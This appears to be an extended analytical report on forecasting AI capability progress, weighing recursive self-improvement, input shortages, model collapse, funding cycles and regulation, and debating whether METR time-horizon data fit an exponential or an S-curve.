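They calculate r by dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research effort. They assume both triple each year, so r is 1. The index is Epoch AI's, and they estimate from Epoch AI's data that multiplying software or computing power by e (about 2.7) adds 6.5 points. The middle term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%, for the loop to sustain itself. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so in this model the loop would sustain itself at Anthropic if switching to 4.8 raised research productivity by more than about 15%.

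Nobody has measured that figure directly, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it roughly, using the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that gain is about 9% a point, which is too little.

The 9% depends on the estimated productivity gain. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a doubling would mean only about 4% per point. Thomas Kwa of METR argued that Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code per day implies that coding agents more than double each researcher's productivity. Even if research output had also risen eightfold, the figure would be 13%.

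The 15% threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on how fast software has been improving. Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 estimate of threefold improvement a year, but also list a 2026 estimate of tenfold. At the tenfold rate, r rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so the engineers' 9% would be enough. They think the fourfold survey answer is very likely too high, but also that each new point now adds more to research than earlier points did. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that internal coding's share of its research computing had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, so most of the change's effect on research may not have appeared yet.

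Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), in a METR note also titled *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call the calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their caution is fair, since changing one input reverses the result. METR's finding that Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast as before doesn't settle the question either, because AI can raise the pace once without the self-improvement loop sustaining itself.

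The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) focuses on research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The forecasters combined three estimates: how much more the best researchers get out of an experiment than typical researchers do, how quickly AI improves at this skill, and how quickly ideas get harder to find. They assumed that AI already does all the research and that only its taste improves. In the median case, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last. But doublings get faster in 38% of simulations, and in 17% each takes at most about 70% as long as the one before. Some of the inputs come from data, and the forecasters acknowledge that the rest are intuitive guesses.

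AI Futures Project's later work treats coding separately. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved the median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. For the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making engineers twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20 times. The gain would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which would take 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. The group also changed its simulations to include the time needed to train a new model before an improved method can help, which made very fast accelerations less likely.

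A speed-up may also be real but short. Suppose training needs two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that one a thousand times cheaper cuts the total cost by almost half, and improving it further saves almost nothing more. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. They also think that acceleration in easily checked work, such as programming and mathematics, is more likely in the near term than general acceleration. People who expect AI to accelerate everything must also assume that better software leads to abilities that no automatic test can score, and there is very little evidence on how strong that link is.

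Some economists expect hardware and money to strengthen the loop. More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for chips that make AI more capable. In a simulation from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), growth became infinite within six years with fully automated software research and 5% automation in other sectors. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives a chance of about 50% that the software loop alone could sustain acceleration, 65% for better chip designs and 80% for producing more chips. The chip loops may be stronger, but they would probably start later because factories take years to build.

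### Power, chips, data and money

The most commonly proposed cause of a plateau is a shortage of inputs such as computing power or training data. Hobbs and colleagues report that since 2010, the computing power used to train frontier models has more than quadrupled each year, while the amount of training data has grown 2.6-fold each year. Neither trend can continue indefinitely. At 2.6-fold annual growth, a stock of data ten times as large as this year's needs would last less than two and a half years.

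In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that electricity supply would allow a training run about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's by 2030. Chip production would allow one about 45,000 times the size, and data one about 100,000 times. All three estimates have wide margins of error. If training runs quadruple in size every year, they will reach the electricity limit first, in about 2029.

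The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power was growing 3.3-fold a year, so chip production had not stalled. But they report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of the year, and that cancellations over three years came to $85 billion. Companies may build some of that capacity elsewhere.

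A hard limit on chips or electricity would not by itself stop progress. Each 2.7-fold rise in computing power or the software level adds an estimated 6.5 points to Epoch AI's index. At that rate, quadrupling computing power every year adds about 9 points a year, and tripling the software level adds about 7. The total of 16 is close to the 15 points a year that the AI Futures forecasters used in mid-2026. If training runs grew only as fast as the stock of chips, computing power would contribute about 8 points a year instead of 9. If training runs stopped growing, software would still contribute about 7, which is roughly the index's pace before reasoning models appeared in late 2024.

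But software might not keep improving at its current pace. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), whose work Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that better methods help much more in large training runs than in small ones. They estimated the yearly gain in pretraining at 2.5-fold at the frontier and 1.5-fold at small scale. Some improvements may therefore be useless until developers have the computing power to exploit them. Or researchers may look for methods that suit large runs because they expect runs to keep growing, and would look for others if growth stopped. Nobody knows which explanation is right, because computing power has never stopped growing for long enough to test them.

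A shortage of data is the constraint with the earliest forecast date. Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in *Will we run out of data?* (2024) that developers would use the whole stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. That period has begun, and the most capable models are still improving. Developers can filter text better, but that is probably a one-time gain. They can also pay experts to write new material or build practice tasks that a computer marks automatically, and AI can help with both. Laboratories publish almost nothing about what they spend on data, so outsiders can't tell whether these substitutes are becoming more expensive.

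Money sets a later limit that is easier to calculate. In December 2025 the AI Futures forecasters put the revenue of frontier AI companies at about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, close to the world's current annual output, around the end of 2031. Revenue growth must slow before then unless AI makes the world economy far larger. There was little sign of this limit in 2026. In their mid-year update, the forecasters noted that Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, although they expected growth to slow to between five- and sevenfold. But investors still fund much of AI companies' spending, and they could lose confidence long before 2031.

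### The one-off gain from reinforcement learning

A more specific argument for a plateau is that the speed-up of 2024 may have been temporary. Companies began to devote a lot of computing power to reinforcement learning, which had previously used a tiny share of it. An activity that uses 1% of a fixed supply of computing power can grow 100-fold, but one that uses half can only double. After that, it can grow only as fast as the total supply. If this shift caused the speed-up in capabilities, progress should slow again once reinforcement learning's share stops rising.

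Hobbs and colleagues expected growth in computing for this kind of training to slow by 2026. In the AI Futures Model post of December 2025, Kokotajlo expected progress to return towards its long-run average "starting about now", and thought a slowdown within a year or two more likely than not. A year later, the slowdown has not come. The group's mid-2026 update still showed the index rising by 15 points a year, and METR's time horizons kept lengthening into November. Pretraining also started to improve faster at OpenAI in 2026, which this explanation doesn't predict. But Kokotajlo's two-year window has a year left, and a gain from pretraining could hide a slowdown in reinforcement learning.

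Developers have not published how much of each model's improvement came from reinforcement learning, or how much computing power that training used. With those figures for three or four successive models, an outsider could estimate how much improvement each further doubling of that computing power adds.

### Whether new methods will keep arriving

In the past, when progress from one method slowed, another method took over, and a series of these S-curves can add up to steady growth. Anyone who predicts a plateau has to explain why this would stop. According to Hobbs and colleagues, some experts argue that current AI works mainly by memorising and combining what it has seen. If so, progress could stall until AI gains a more flexible kind of reasoning. Other researchers disagree, and some evidence suggests that advanced models do carry out parts of real reasoning. Kokotajlo expects fast progress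 but finds it plausible that two weaknesses of today's models could limit it: they don't keep learning after training as people do, and they need far more examples than people do.

Under the growth law, if research effort stays fixed and ideas get harder to find, growth keeps slowing but never stops. Rising difficulty alone therefore doesn't cause a plateau, which requires a ceiling, such as a limit on how efficient a program can be. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. No one has shown a comparable ceiling for general capability.

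AI systems that do research could find new methods faster, but they might also use up the easy improvements sooner. Whether new methods keep coming therefore depends on the return to research, which is poorly measured and also determines whether acceleration sustains itself. A confident forecast of a plateau requires a low estimate of this return, and a confident forecast of runaway acceleration requires a high one.

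### Training on AI-written text

The best-known technical cause of decline is model collapse, in which models trained on the output of other models get steadily worse. Suppose a phrase appears in one of every 1,000 sentences that people write. A sample of 1,000 sentences has about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of missing it. A model that learns only from that sample may never produce the phrase, so the next model, trained on its output, can't learn it either. Each generation of models loses more of what was in the human writing, starting with what was rarest.

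In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate text, fine-tuned the next model on that text, and repeated the process. Perplexity on real text worsened from about 20 to 28. When they kept a random 10% of the original articles in each round, the models got only slightly worse.

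In practice developers add AI-written text to what they already have and don't throw the human text away. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) tested that case in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, using small models of language, molecules and images. Performance got worse over the generations when new AI-made data replaced the old, but not when the data accumulated. They also proved a version of the result for simple linear models. With replacement, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations n. With accumulation, it grows in proportion to

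1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which never exceeds 1.65. However many generations follow, the error stays below 1.65 times its first value.

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob et al., 2024) argues that keeping real data alongside accumulating synthetic data may not be enough to prevent model collapse. In its theory, a model can stop improving as its training set grows even if only 1% of the data is poor synthetic data. That is a serious result for anyone relying on ever more web text, but it predicts a plateau rather than a decline. The theory also assumes the synthetic data is unfiltered, whereas developers discard much of the text they collect and can check AI-written programs and proofs before training on them.

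Model collapse can slow progress at the frontier, but there is no obvious way it could make the best available models worse. Developers still have their old models and their archives of text from before 2023, and they test each new model before release, so they can keep selling the old one if the new one is worse. To show that collapse even slows progress noticeably, researchers would need to know how much AI-written text survives filtering and how it affects a frontier-size model, and neither figure is public.

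### A funding collapse

AI research has lost funding twice. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that AI had failed to deliver what its supporters promised, and that its methods broke down on problems of realistic size. The government then cut support for most of the country's AI research. In the United States, the military research agency DARPA shifted from open-ended work to projects with direct military uses.

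The AI downturn of the late 1980s began in business. Companies had bought expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists, but the rules were costly to keep up to date. Companies had also bought expensive computers built to run the AI programming language Lisp. Ordinary workstations became good enough to run the same programs, and the market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987. DARPA also cut its AI spending around the same time. Symbolics, the best-known maker of Lisp machines, went bankrupt in 1993.

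People who predict a decline often cite the AI winters, periods when funding fell after AI failed to deliver what was promised. The winters are good evidence that funding can fall quickly, but they give little reason to think that capability falls too. After the Lisp market collapsed, customers of the failed companies lost products and support, but research kept advancing. In 1988 the chess computer Deep Thought became the first to beat a grandmaster in a tournament, and a year later researchers at Bell Labs trained a neural network to read handwritten postcodes.

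A collapse now could slow progress more than one in 1988, because frontier research depends on far more expensive equipment than it did then. But if computing capacity has been growing 3.3-fold a year, about 70% of it is less than a year old. Assuming that chips last five years, most of today's stock would still work in 2030 even if nobody bought more. Creditors would have good reason to keep it running as long as customers paid more than the cost of electricity and staff. A bankrupt company might still withdraw its best model, and if that model led the field, users would have only less capable ones until a rival caught up.

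No one has measured how far spending would have to fall before progress stopped. The rough split above suggests that freezing the size of training runs would remove a little over half the yearly gain, but a crash in spending would also cut the experiments and salaries behind the software improvements.

### Cheaper models and deliberate restriction

A provider with limited chips has to divide them between training, research and customers. It can free some chips by serving customers a smaller model or letting the model reason for less time. The pressure to do this increases if AI becomes more useful in the company's own laboratory, as the rapid growth of internal coding at OpenAI suggests. Competition works against this pressure, since dissatisfied customers can move to another provider.

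Outsiders find it hard to prove that a service has become worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reports that GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether numbers were prime fell from 84% in the March version to 51% in the June version. Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, had criticised an earlier version of the study, which tested only prime numbers. The newer model had mostly switched from guessing "prime" to guessing "not prime", and they argued that a change in behaviour is not the same as a loss of capability. Their objection is sound, but customers still lose something when prompts that used to work stop working.

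Deliberate restriction is the cause most able to lower the frontier, since a government could order a company to withdraw its best model, or the company could do so after an accident. Neither could withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. Limits on training or the computing power for it only slow the arrival of better models. Cunningham and colleagues think the Trump administration's response to Anthropic's Mythos model, after an earlier hands-off approach, is a reason to take political barriers more seriously. Technical forecasts often leave such barriers out. Since mid-2026 the AI Futures forecasters have stated that their dates assume progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a delay caused by a restriction would not show that their account of the technology was wrong.

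### What would count against each cause

| Proposed cause | Measured link | Missing link | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research enough to sustain acceleration | Engineers report large gains from AI, and software improves at least threefold a year | How much research output rises with each point of capability | In trials at several laboratories, a model one index point better raises research output by less than 5% |
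| Power, chips or money run short | Growth in computing capacity, training runs and revenue | How fast software improves once training runs stop growing | The index gains 15 points a year for two years while the largest training runs less than double each year |
| Human-written data runs out | Training data has grown 2.6-fold a year | The cost and quality of substitutes | Models keep improving at the same pace for two years with no new human text |
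| The gain from reinforcement learning was a one-off | Its share of computing power rose from a very low level | How much of the progress since 2024 came from it | The index still gains 15 points a year at the end of 2027, with that share no longer rising |
| AI-written text degrades new models | Small models get worse when they train only on model output | How much AI text survives filtering, and its effect on large models | A model trained on web text from 2027 predicts human writing as well as one of equal size trained on text from before 2023 |
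| Funding collapses | Past cuts closed research programmes and companies | How far spending must fall before progress stops | Investment halves and the best scores keep rising at the same pace for two years |
| Providers serve cheaper models | Particular services have changed for the worse on particular tasks | How often this happens, and to how many users | Monthly private tests of a fixed-price subscription show no fall over two years |
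| Governments or companies restrict AI | A withdrawn model is no longer available | Whether a restriction would cover every capable developer | Another developer offers the restricted ability to the public within months |

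## Why the same data fit an exponential and an S-curve

If AI progress is about to level off, the slowdown may already show in the measurements. Researchers have looked for it by fitting curves to METR's time horizons. METR sees exponential growth with no sign of slowing. In February 2026 another group fitted an S-curve to the same time horizons and found that the curve had passed its midpoint eight months earlier. The same data can support both conclusions because the early part of an S-curve is very nearly exponential.

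### How an S-curve slows down

The standard S-curve is the logistic:

h(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t−t₀)))

Here h is the time horizon at time t, L is the ceiling, and k is the growth rate at the start. The inflection point is t₀, when h is half of L. Dividing the slope of the curve by its height gives its growth rate:

growth rate of h = k(1 − h/L)

An exponential grows at a constant rate k, while a logistic starts at a rate close to k, which then falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling reached. If the horizon h follows a logistic with ceiling L and doubles every 4 months at first, its doubling time at any later moment is 4 / (1 − h/L) months.

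| Share of the ceiling reached | Doubling time at the current growth rate | Time since passing 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.2 months | – |
| 10% | 4.4 months | 4 months |
| 25% | 5.3 months | 11 months |
| 50% | 8 months | 17 months |
| 75% | 16 months | 23 months |
| 90% | 40 months | 30 months |

The doubling times hold only if the growth rate stops falling at that moment. On the logistic curve, a horizon that has reached half the ceiling never doubles again.

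At 5% of the ceiling, an S-curve's slowdown is too small to see. It lengthens a 4-month doubling time to about 4.2 months, which reduces a year's growth from eightfold to about 7.2-fold. According to a METR note on modelling choices (2026), the uncertainty in a model's horizon is often a factor of two in both directions, which is more than enough to hide that difference.

Even the inflection point of an S-curve, halfway to its ceiling, is hard to detect. A logistic curve falls below the exponential it initially follows by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached, so it is 5% lower at 5% of the ceiling and 50% lower at the inflection point. A single AI model measured at the inflection point could therefore still be within METR's margin of error of the exponential.

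Early data also say very little about where the ceiling is. While h is small compared with L, the formula is close to

h(t) ≈ L e^(−kt₀) × e^(kt)

Early data determine the growth rate k and the product L e^(−kt₀), but not the ceiling L and the inflection point t₀ separately. With a 4-month doubling time, raising the ceiling tenfold and moving the inflection point 13 months later gives the same early curve.

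METR gives two reasons for not fitting a logistic curve. Small changes in the data can move the curve's estimated ceiling enormously, and METR has seen no evidence of growth slowing down. The second reason is weaker, because a logistic curve in its early stages wouldn't show any such evidence either.

### An S-curve with its midpoint in June 2025

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) of the University of Pennsylvania fitted a logistic curve to data from the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Their best curve had its inflection point on 6 June 2025 and a mean squared error of 27.37, compared with 339.93 for METR's exponential.

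A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, so an inflection point in June 2025 implies a low ceiling. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that METR's readings for the best models around that date were 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, which would put the ceiling between about 3 and 3.7 hours.

The comparison of the two errors is biased towards the S-curve because it scores both fits in minutes. Ge and colleagues chose their curve to minimise squared error in minutes, whereas METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons. The gap between the errors is therefore less decisive than it looks.

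Squared error in minutes also gives the newest models most of the weight in the fit. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes. A curve that gives it 8 minutes is wrong by a factor of two, but adds only 4², or 16, to the total squared error. GPT-5 had a horizon of 137 minutes. A curve that is 10% too high for GPT-5 adds 13.7², or 188, which is nearly twelve times as much. On a logarithmic scale, the mistake about GPT-4 counts about 53 times as much as the one about GPT-5.

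Either scale can be reasonable. Someone who needs to predict next year's horizon to within an hour cares about errors in minutes. But on that scale, a handful of models from 2025 almost entirely determine the answer to whether growth is slowing.

Even on equal terms, the S-curve would have an advantage, because a logistic with a very high ceiling and a very late inflection point approaches an exponential. The best logistic therefore always fits the data at least as well as the best exponential. A better test is how well each curve predicts models not used to fit it. Ge and colleagues had too few models to set any aside, and they acknowledge that comparing the two curves' errors is not fair.

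### Multiplying S-curves together

Ge and colleagues also propose a reason why growth might have looked exponential until now. They split a model's ability into base ability, which comes mainly from pretraining, and reasoning:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base ability and reasoning ability each follow their own S-curve over time, and reasoning ability is set to zero for models without reasoning. The two γ parameters set how much each ability contributes. In the fitted version, base ability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. Reasoning ability was projected to reach its own inflection point on 6 June 2026.

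The product of any number of S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points provably grows exponentially before the first inflection point, keeps growing fast until the last one, and then flattens. This is because the growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its parts. Three S-curves that each start at rate k give a total of 3k, which drops to about 2k once the first has levelled off, then to k, then to zero. With noisy data, an observer could easily mistake most of that growth for a single exponential.

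Under the theorem, though, the growth rate can only fall, whereas METR's doubling time shortened from about seven months to about three and a half. The two-part formula can produce a speed-up, because reasoning contributes nothing until late 2024. But another new method could then produce another speed-up, and the formula doesn't limit how many there will be. Ge and colleagues accept this. They say that progress will plateau without a further breakthrough on the scale of reasoning, and that deciding whether to expect one requires knowledge of the field.

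Ge and colleagues also tried the two-part formula with exponentials and with flexible curves. The S-curve version had an error of 203.69, the flexible version 511.80 and the exponential version 2,874.67, which they take as a sign that S-shaped growth is more plausible. That inference is doubtful, because setting γ₂ close to zero turns the two-part exponential into an ordinary exponential, and METR's ordinary exponential had an error of only 339.93. The curve's shape therefore can't explain why the two-part exponential did eight times worse. More likely, the gap arose because Ge and colleagues fitted the two-part versions to passes and failures on individual tasks and then scored them in minutes.

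### The models that came next

The paper claims that data alone cannot rule out either continued exponential growth or a plateau, and that both are plausible. The mathematics of the logistic curve supports this. The paper also makes a bolder claim, that the data do not support exponential growth even in the short term.

METR had already published a result that bore on the bold claim. Its reading for Claude Opus 4.5 came out on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the paper, but the paper's data stop with a model released in November. At 4 hours 49 minutes, Opus 4.5 was more than an hour above the ceiling of the single S-curve. METR's interval for the reading included that ceiling, so it did not refute the curve, but including the reading would have changed the fit greatly. A miss of 69 minutes adds about 4,800 to the total squared error, which was about 410 for the original 15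 models.

METR added Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026, eleven days after the paper's date. After correcting a mistake in its method in March, METR put the model's horizon at almost 12 hours. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander ranks the projection first among S-curves that forecasters announced too early, ahead of official forecasts of birth rates and solar power.

The exact figure for Opus 4.6 is sensitive to the choice of tasks and curve. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, and other reasonable choices of curve reduced it by up to 35%. But 7 hours 11 minutes is still about twice the ceiling. METR had also moved to a larger task set by then, although it reported that the new set generally gave horizons within the old margins of error (METR, 2026).

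The data took longer to contradict the two-part version. Its forecast stayed close to METR's seven-month exponential until about 3 July 2026. Starting from GPT-5's measured horizon, that exponential gives about 4 hours for February and 6 hours for June. From June, both parts would have been past their inflection points, so neither could double again and the horizon would have stayed below about 25 hours. In METR's November update, GPT-6 Astra's horizon was about 40 hours, which exceeded that limit.

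The seven-month exponential also failed, since it gives only about 10 hours for November. The new results therefore count against two S-curves and one exponential in particular, but they don't settle whether growth is exponential or S-shaped. A logistic with a ceiling of 1,000 hours would be at only 4% of that ceiling by now and would fit the readings about as well as a faster exponential.

Someone who favours S-curves could now add a third one, perhaps for AI's help with AI research. That may be correct, but it is a forecast only if they say in advance when the third curve will bend and how high it will go.

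### Why METR's chart stopped for six months

On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its public chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It added no further models until 20 November, so readers in the autumn saw a line that ended in May and might have mistaken it for a plateau.

In its progress report for February, METR (2026) had already called the task set nearly saturated. The set had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and the best models failed too few of them for METR to estimate precisely the task length at which they succeed half the time.

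A few unexpected failures on easy tasks can substantially change a model's estimated time horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. When METR recalculated as if Opus 4.6 had passed them all, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better. Failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it drops to 50% success at a longer task length.

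Errors in the recorded human times probably inflate the horizons of the best models, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones whose times are too high by chance. METR roughly estimated that correcting for this would lower recent horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. Part of the steep rise just before the pause may therefore be an artefact of the tests, which weakens the evidence that progress accelerated in those months.

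The November update from Kinniment and colleagues restarted the series. According to Newsroom America, it added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended tasks.

### Disputes over the vertical axis

Whether and where a curve has an inflection point also depends on the scale. If the horizon in hours follows a logistic curve, it has an inflection point, but its logarithm has none because its growth slows from the start. If the logarithm follows an S-curve, the horizon in hours keeps accelerating for a while after the logarithm's growth has begun to slow. A claim that AI has passed its inflection point is therefore unclear unless the speaker names the scale.

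METR assumes in its scale that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Drew Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested this assumption by reanalyzing METR's data. They fitted one flexible curve, shared by all the models, that converts human time into difficulty for AI. On average, their version predicted successes and failures on groups of tasks left out of the fitting better than the METR-style formula did, by all 12 of their scoring measures.

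The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model in the flat stretch can multiply its horizon with only a small gain in ability, so a forecaster who treats equal multiples as equal gains will overestimate its progress.

This does little to weaken the evidence for the overall trend. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, and their estimates of the models' abilities match METR's horizons almost exactly after rescaling. Their warning applies more to the future. Tasks longer than 30 hours might contain another flat stretch, or an unusually steep one, that METR's formula would not reveal. A steep stretch could make AI progress appear to plateau, and a flat one could make it appear to take off. Human time may also be the wrong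 measure for other kinds of work. They point to METR's tests on understanding video, where human time predicted AI success poorly.

The doubling time is much more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. Multiplying every horizon by the same number moves the line up or down on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope.

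Naam found that horizons estimated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own research work. If the ratio stayed at 33, ability at real work would double as fast as ability on benchmarks and stay about five doublings behind, or a year and a half at the recent pace. But Naam reports that the gap is widening. If so, ability at real work is doubling more slowly, and extending the benchmark trend will overestimate it by more each year.

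Lewis argues that the exponential may have more to do with how long tasks take people than with how AI improves. As tasks get harder, the time a person needs for them rises exponentially. On METR's tasks, each gain of 6 percentage points in success rate corresponds to about one doubling of the time horizon. If success rates rise by the same number of points each year, the horizon in hours will therefore grow exponentially.

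An employer who pays for work by the hour still has good reason to prefer the chart in hours, but that chart's upward curve is weak evidence that AI itself is improving faster each year.

### Epoch AI's test for a break in the trend

Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results on each of four measures and checked how well they predicted results up to six months later. It then added the next result and repeated the process. This is a better method than comparing how well curves fit old data, because an extra adjustable number doesn't help a curve much unless it improves the predictions.

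The three measures that sped up were Epoch AI's index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index built from mathematics tests. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted these measures best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several curves that keep bending upwards did nearly as well, so the test does not show whether the speed-up was a single step or part of a continuing acceleration.

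The one measure without a speed-up uses WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks, and a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch AI suggests that developers hadn't trained their models to work under WeirdML's tight limits on attempts and tools. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a break in the trend.

Two of the eight curves allowed progress to slow down, but none was an S-curve, which levels off towards a ceiling. The test is therefore good evidence that progress on measures that rely on programming and mathematics sped up in 2024 rather than continuing steadily, but it is not evidence for or against a later plateau.

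Lewis doubts even the speed-up, because the measures that show it may share an artefact. Reasoning models arrived in 2024, at about the same time as many new benchmarks in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. Lewis calculates that benchmarks released since then separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. Steady progress could then look like a speed-up only because testers had switched to benchmarks that magnify it. Epoch AI's formula is meant to correct for differences in sharpness, but it works only if scores on every benchmark follow a curve of the same shape.

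METR's task set has a similar division. Its shortest tasks are single actions, while the longer ones need many correct steps in a row. Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 95% to 99% raises its success rate on a 20-step task from 36% to 82%. Lewis finds that METR's trend bends at roughly the point where models have mastered the single actions and start to improve on the longer tasks.

If Lewis is right, the speed-ups in the time horizon and Epoch AI's index do not confirm each other, because both bends come from a change in the tests. WeirdML, a single benchmark that separates models less sharply, shows no bend, which fits Lewis's account. But this fits Epoch AI's explanation just as well, and Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive. Testers could find out which explanation is right by running models from before and after 2024 on one set of tasks that separates them equally sharply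 at every level of difficulty. The bend should disappear if Lewis is right and remain if Epoch AI is. Under either explanation, the newer models are better than the older ones, because an artefact of this kind distorts the size of the gains but not the order of the models.

The same ambiguity affects the later claim that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. METR drew a steeper line through Anthropic's recent models. The forum post *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) instead fits a jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, and this also matches the points quite well. That rate is within METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times, so both fits show progress speeding up. They differ on how much of the gain came from a jump that may not recur, and the chart has too few points to show which is right.

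### Which ceilings the data can exclude

The growth rate formula also gives a lower bound on the ceiling. Suppose measurements show that the growth rate has fallen by no more than a quarter. On a logistic, the horizon is then at most a quarter of the ceiling, so if the horizon is forty hours, the ceiling is at least 160 hours.

This result would refute a claim that progress was about to stop at 100 hours. But a fourfold increase is only two doublings, which take about seven months at the recent pace. A trend with no visible bend is therefore compatible with a ceiling that AI would begin to approach within a year. It also can't rule out a sudden stop, such as one caused by a blockade of chip exports or a ban on large training runs, because no slowdown has to come first.

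Similarly, people who expect a plateau can't infer a ceiling just because an S-curve fits the data, but they could detect one soon after the inflection point. If the doubling time lengthened from four months to eight and stayed there, the horizon would grow 2.8-fold in a year instead of eightfold. That difference is larger than METR's usual margin of error for one model, and several models in a row on the slower trend would make it clear. Public measurements so far show no such slowdown.

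A fit can show that growth was faster in one period than in another, but not that it will keep accelerating. One of the curves in Epoch AI's test rises to infinity at a finite date. That date, like a low ceiling on an S-curve, would come from the formula the forecaster chose, long before the data could confirm it.

Forecasters can do better when they know the limit from another source. As Alexander points out, someone forecasting an epidemic can use the number of people who can catch the disease instead of guessing the limit from the first few weeks of cases. Nobody has a comparable number for AI.

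## Comparing AI with past technologies

Nobody knows how capable AI can become, but forecasters can count how often progress in other technologies stopped, jumped or went backwards. They can use these counts as a prior for AI, then adjust it using evidence about AI. The difficulty is deciding which technologies to count.

### The outside view

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was on a team writing a textbook on decision-making for Israeli schools. The members estimated they needed another 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked one of them, an expert on school curricula, how similar teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken at least seven years. He had given much the same estimate as everyone else despite knowing this. The team finished eight years later.

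The members had taken the inside view, which means reasoning from the details of the case, such as the plan, the people and the work done so far. Taking the outside view means setting most of those details aside and looking at what happened in similar cases. Kahneman and Amos Tversky recommended in 1979 that forecasters start from the record of similar cases and then adjust for how their own case differs.

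Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish planning researcher, developed a routine for forecasting the costs of large projects from those of similar past projects. In the data he and his colleagues collected, rail projects had overrun their budgets by 45% on average. In 2004 Britain's transport ministry began telling planners to add 40% to the estimated cost of a rail project if they could accept an even chance of overrunning, and 57% if they could accept only a one-in-five chance. Planners could make these adjustments without knowing why their own project might go wrong.

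Most arguments about AI progress take the inside view, since they start from how developers build AI or from AI's own record. The outside view, which compares a case with similar past cases, would be a useful check on them. But Flyvbjerg could compare a new railway with dozens of earlier ones, and there is no such collection of past AIs.

### One case, many classes

The reference class problem is that one case belongs to many classes, and those classes have different base rates. The logician John Venn described it in 1866. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Both figures can be true. But an English person with tuberculosis belongs to both groups, and the figures support opposite conclusions about whether that person should live there.

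In 1949 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class with reliable statistics, which here would be English people with tuberculosis who moved to Madeira. Often there are too few such people to count. There may also be two equally narrow classes, such as English patients over 50 and English patients who smoke. Hájek (2007) argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem affects people who treat probability as a degree of belief, because they have to decide which facts to base that belief on. Some philosophers had thought it affected only those who define probability as a frequency.

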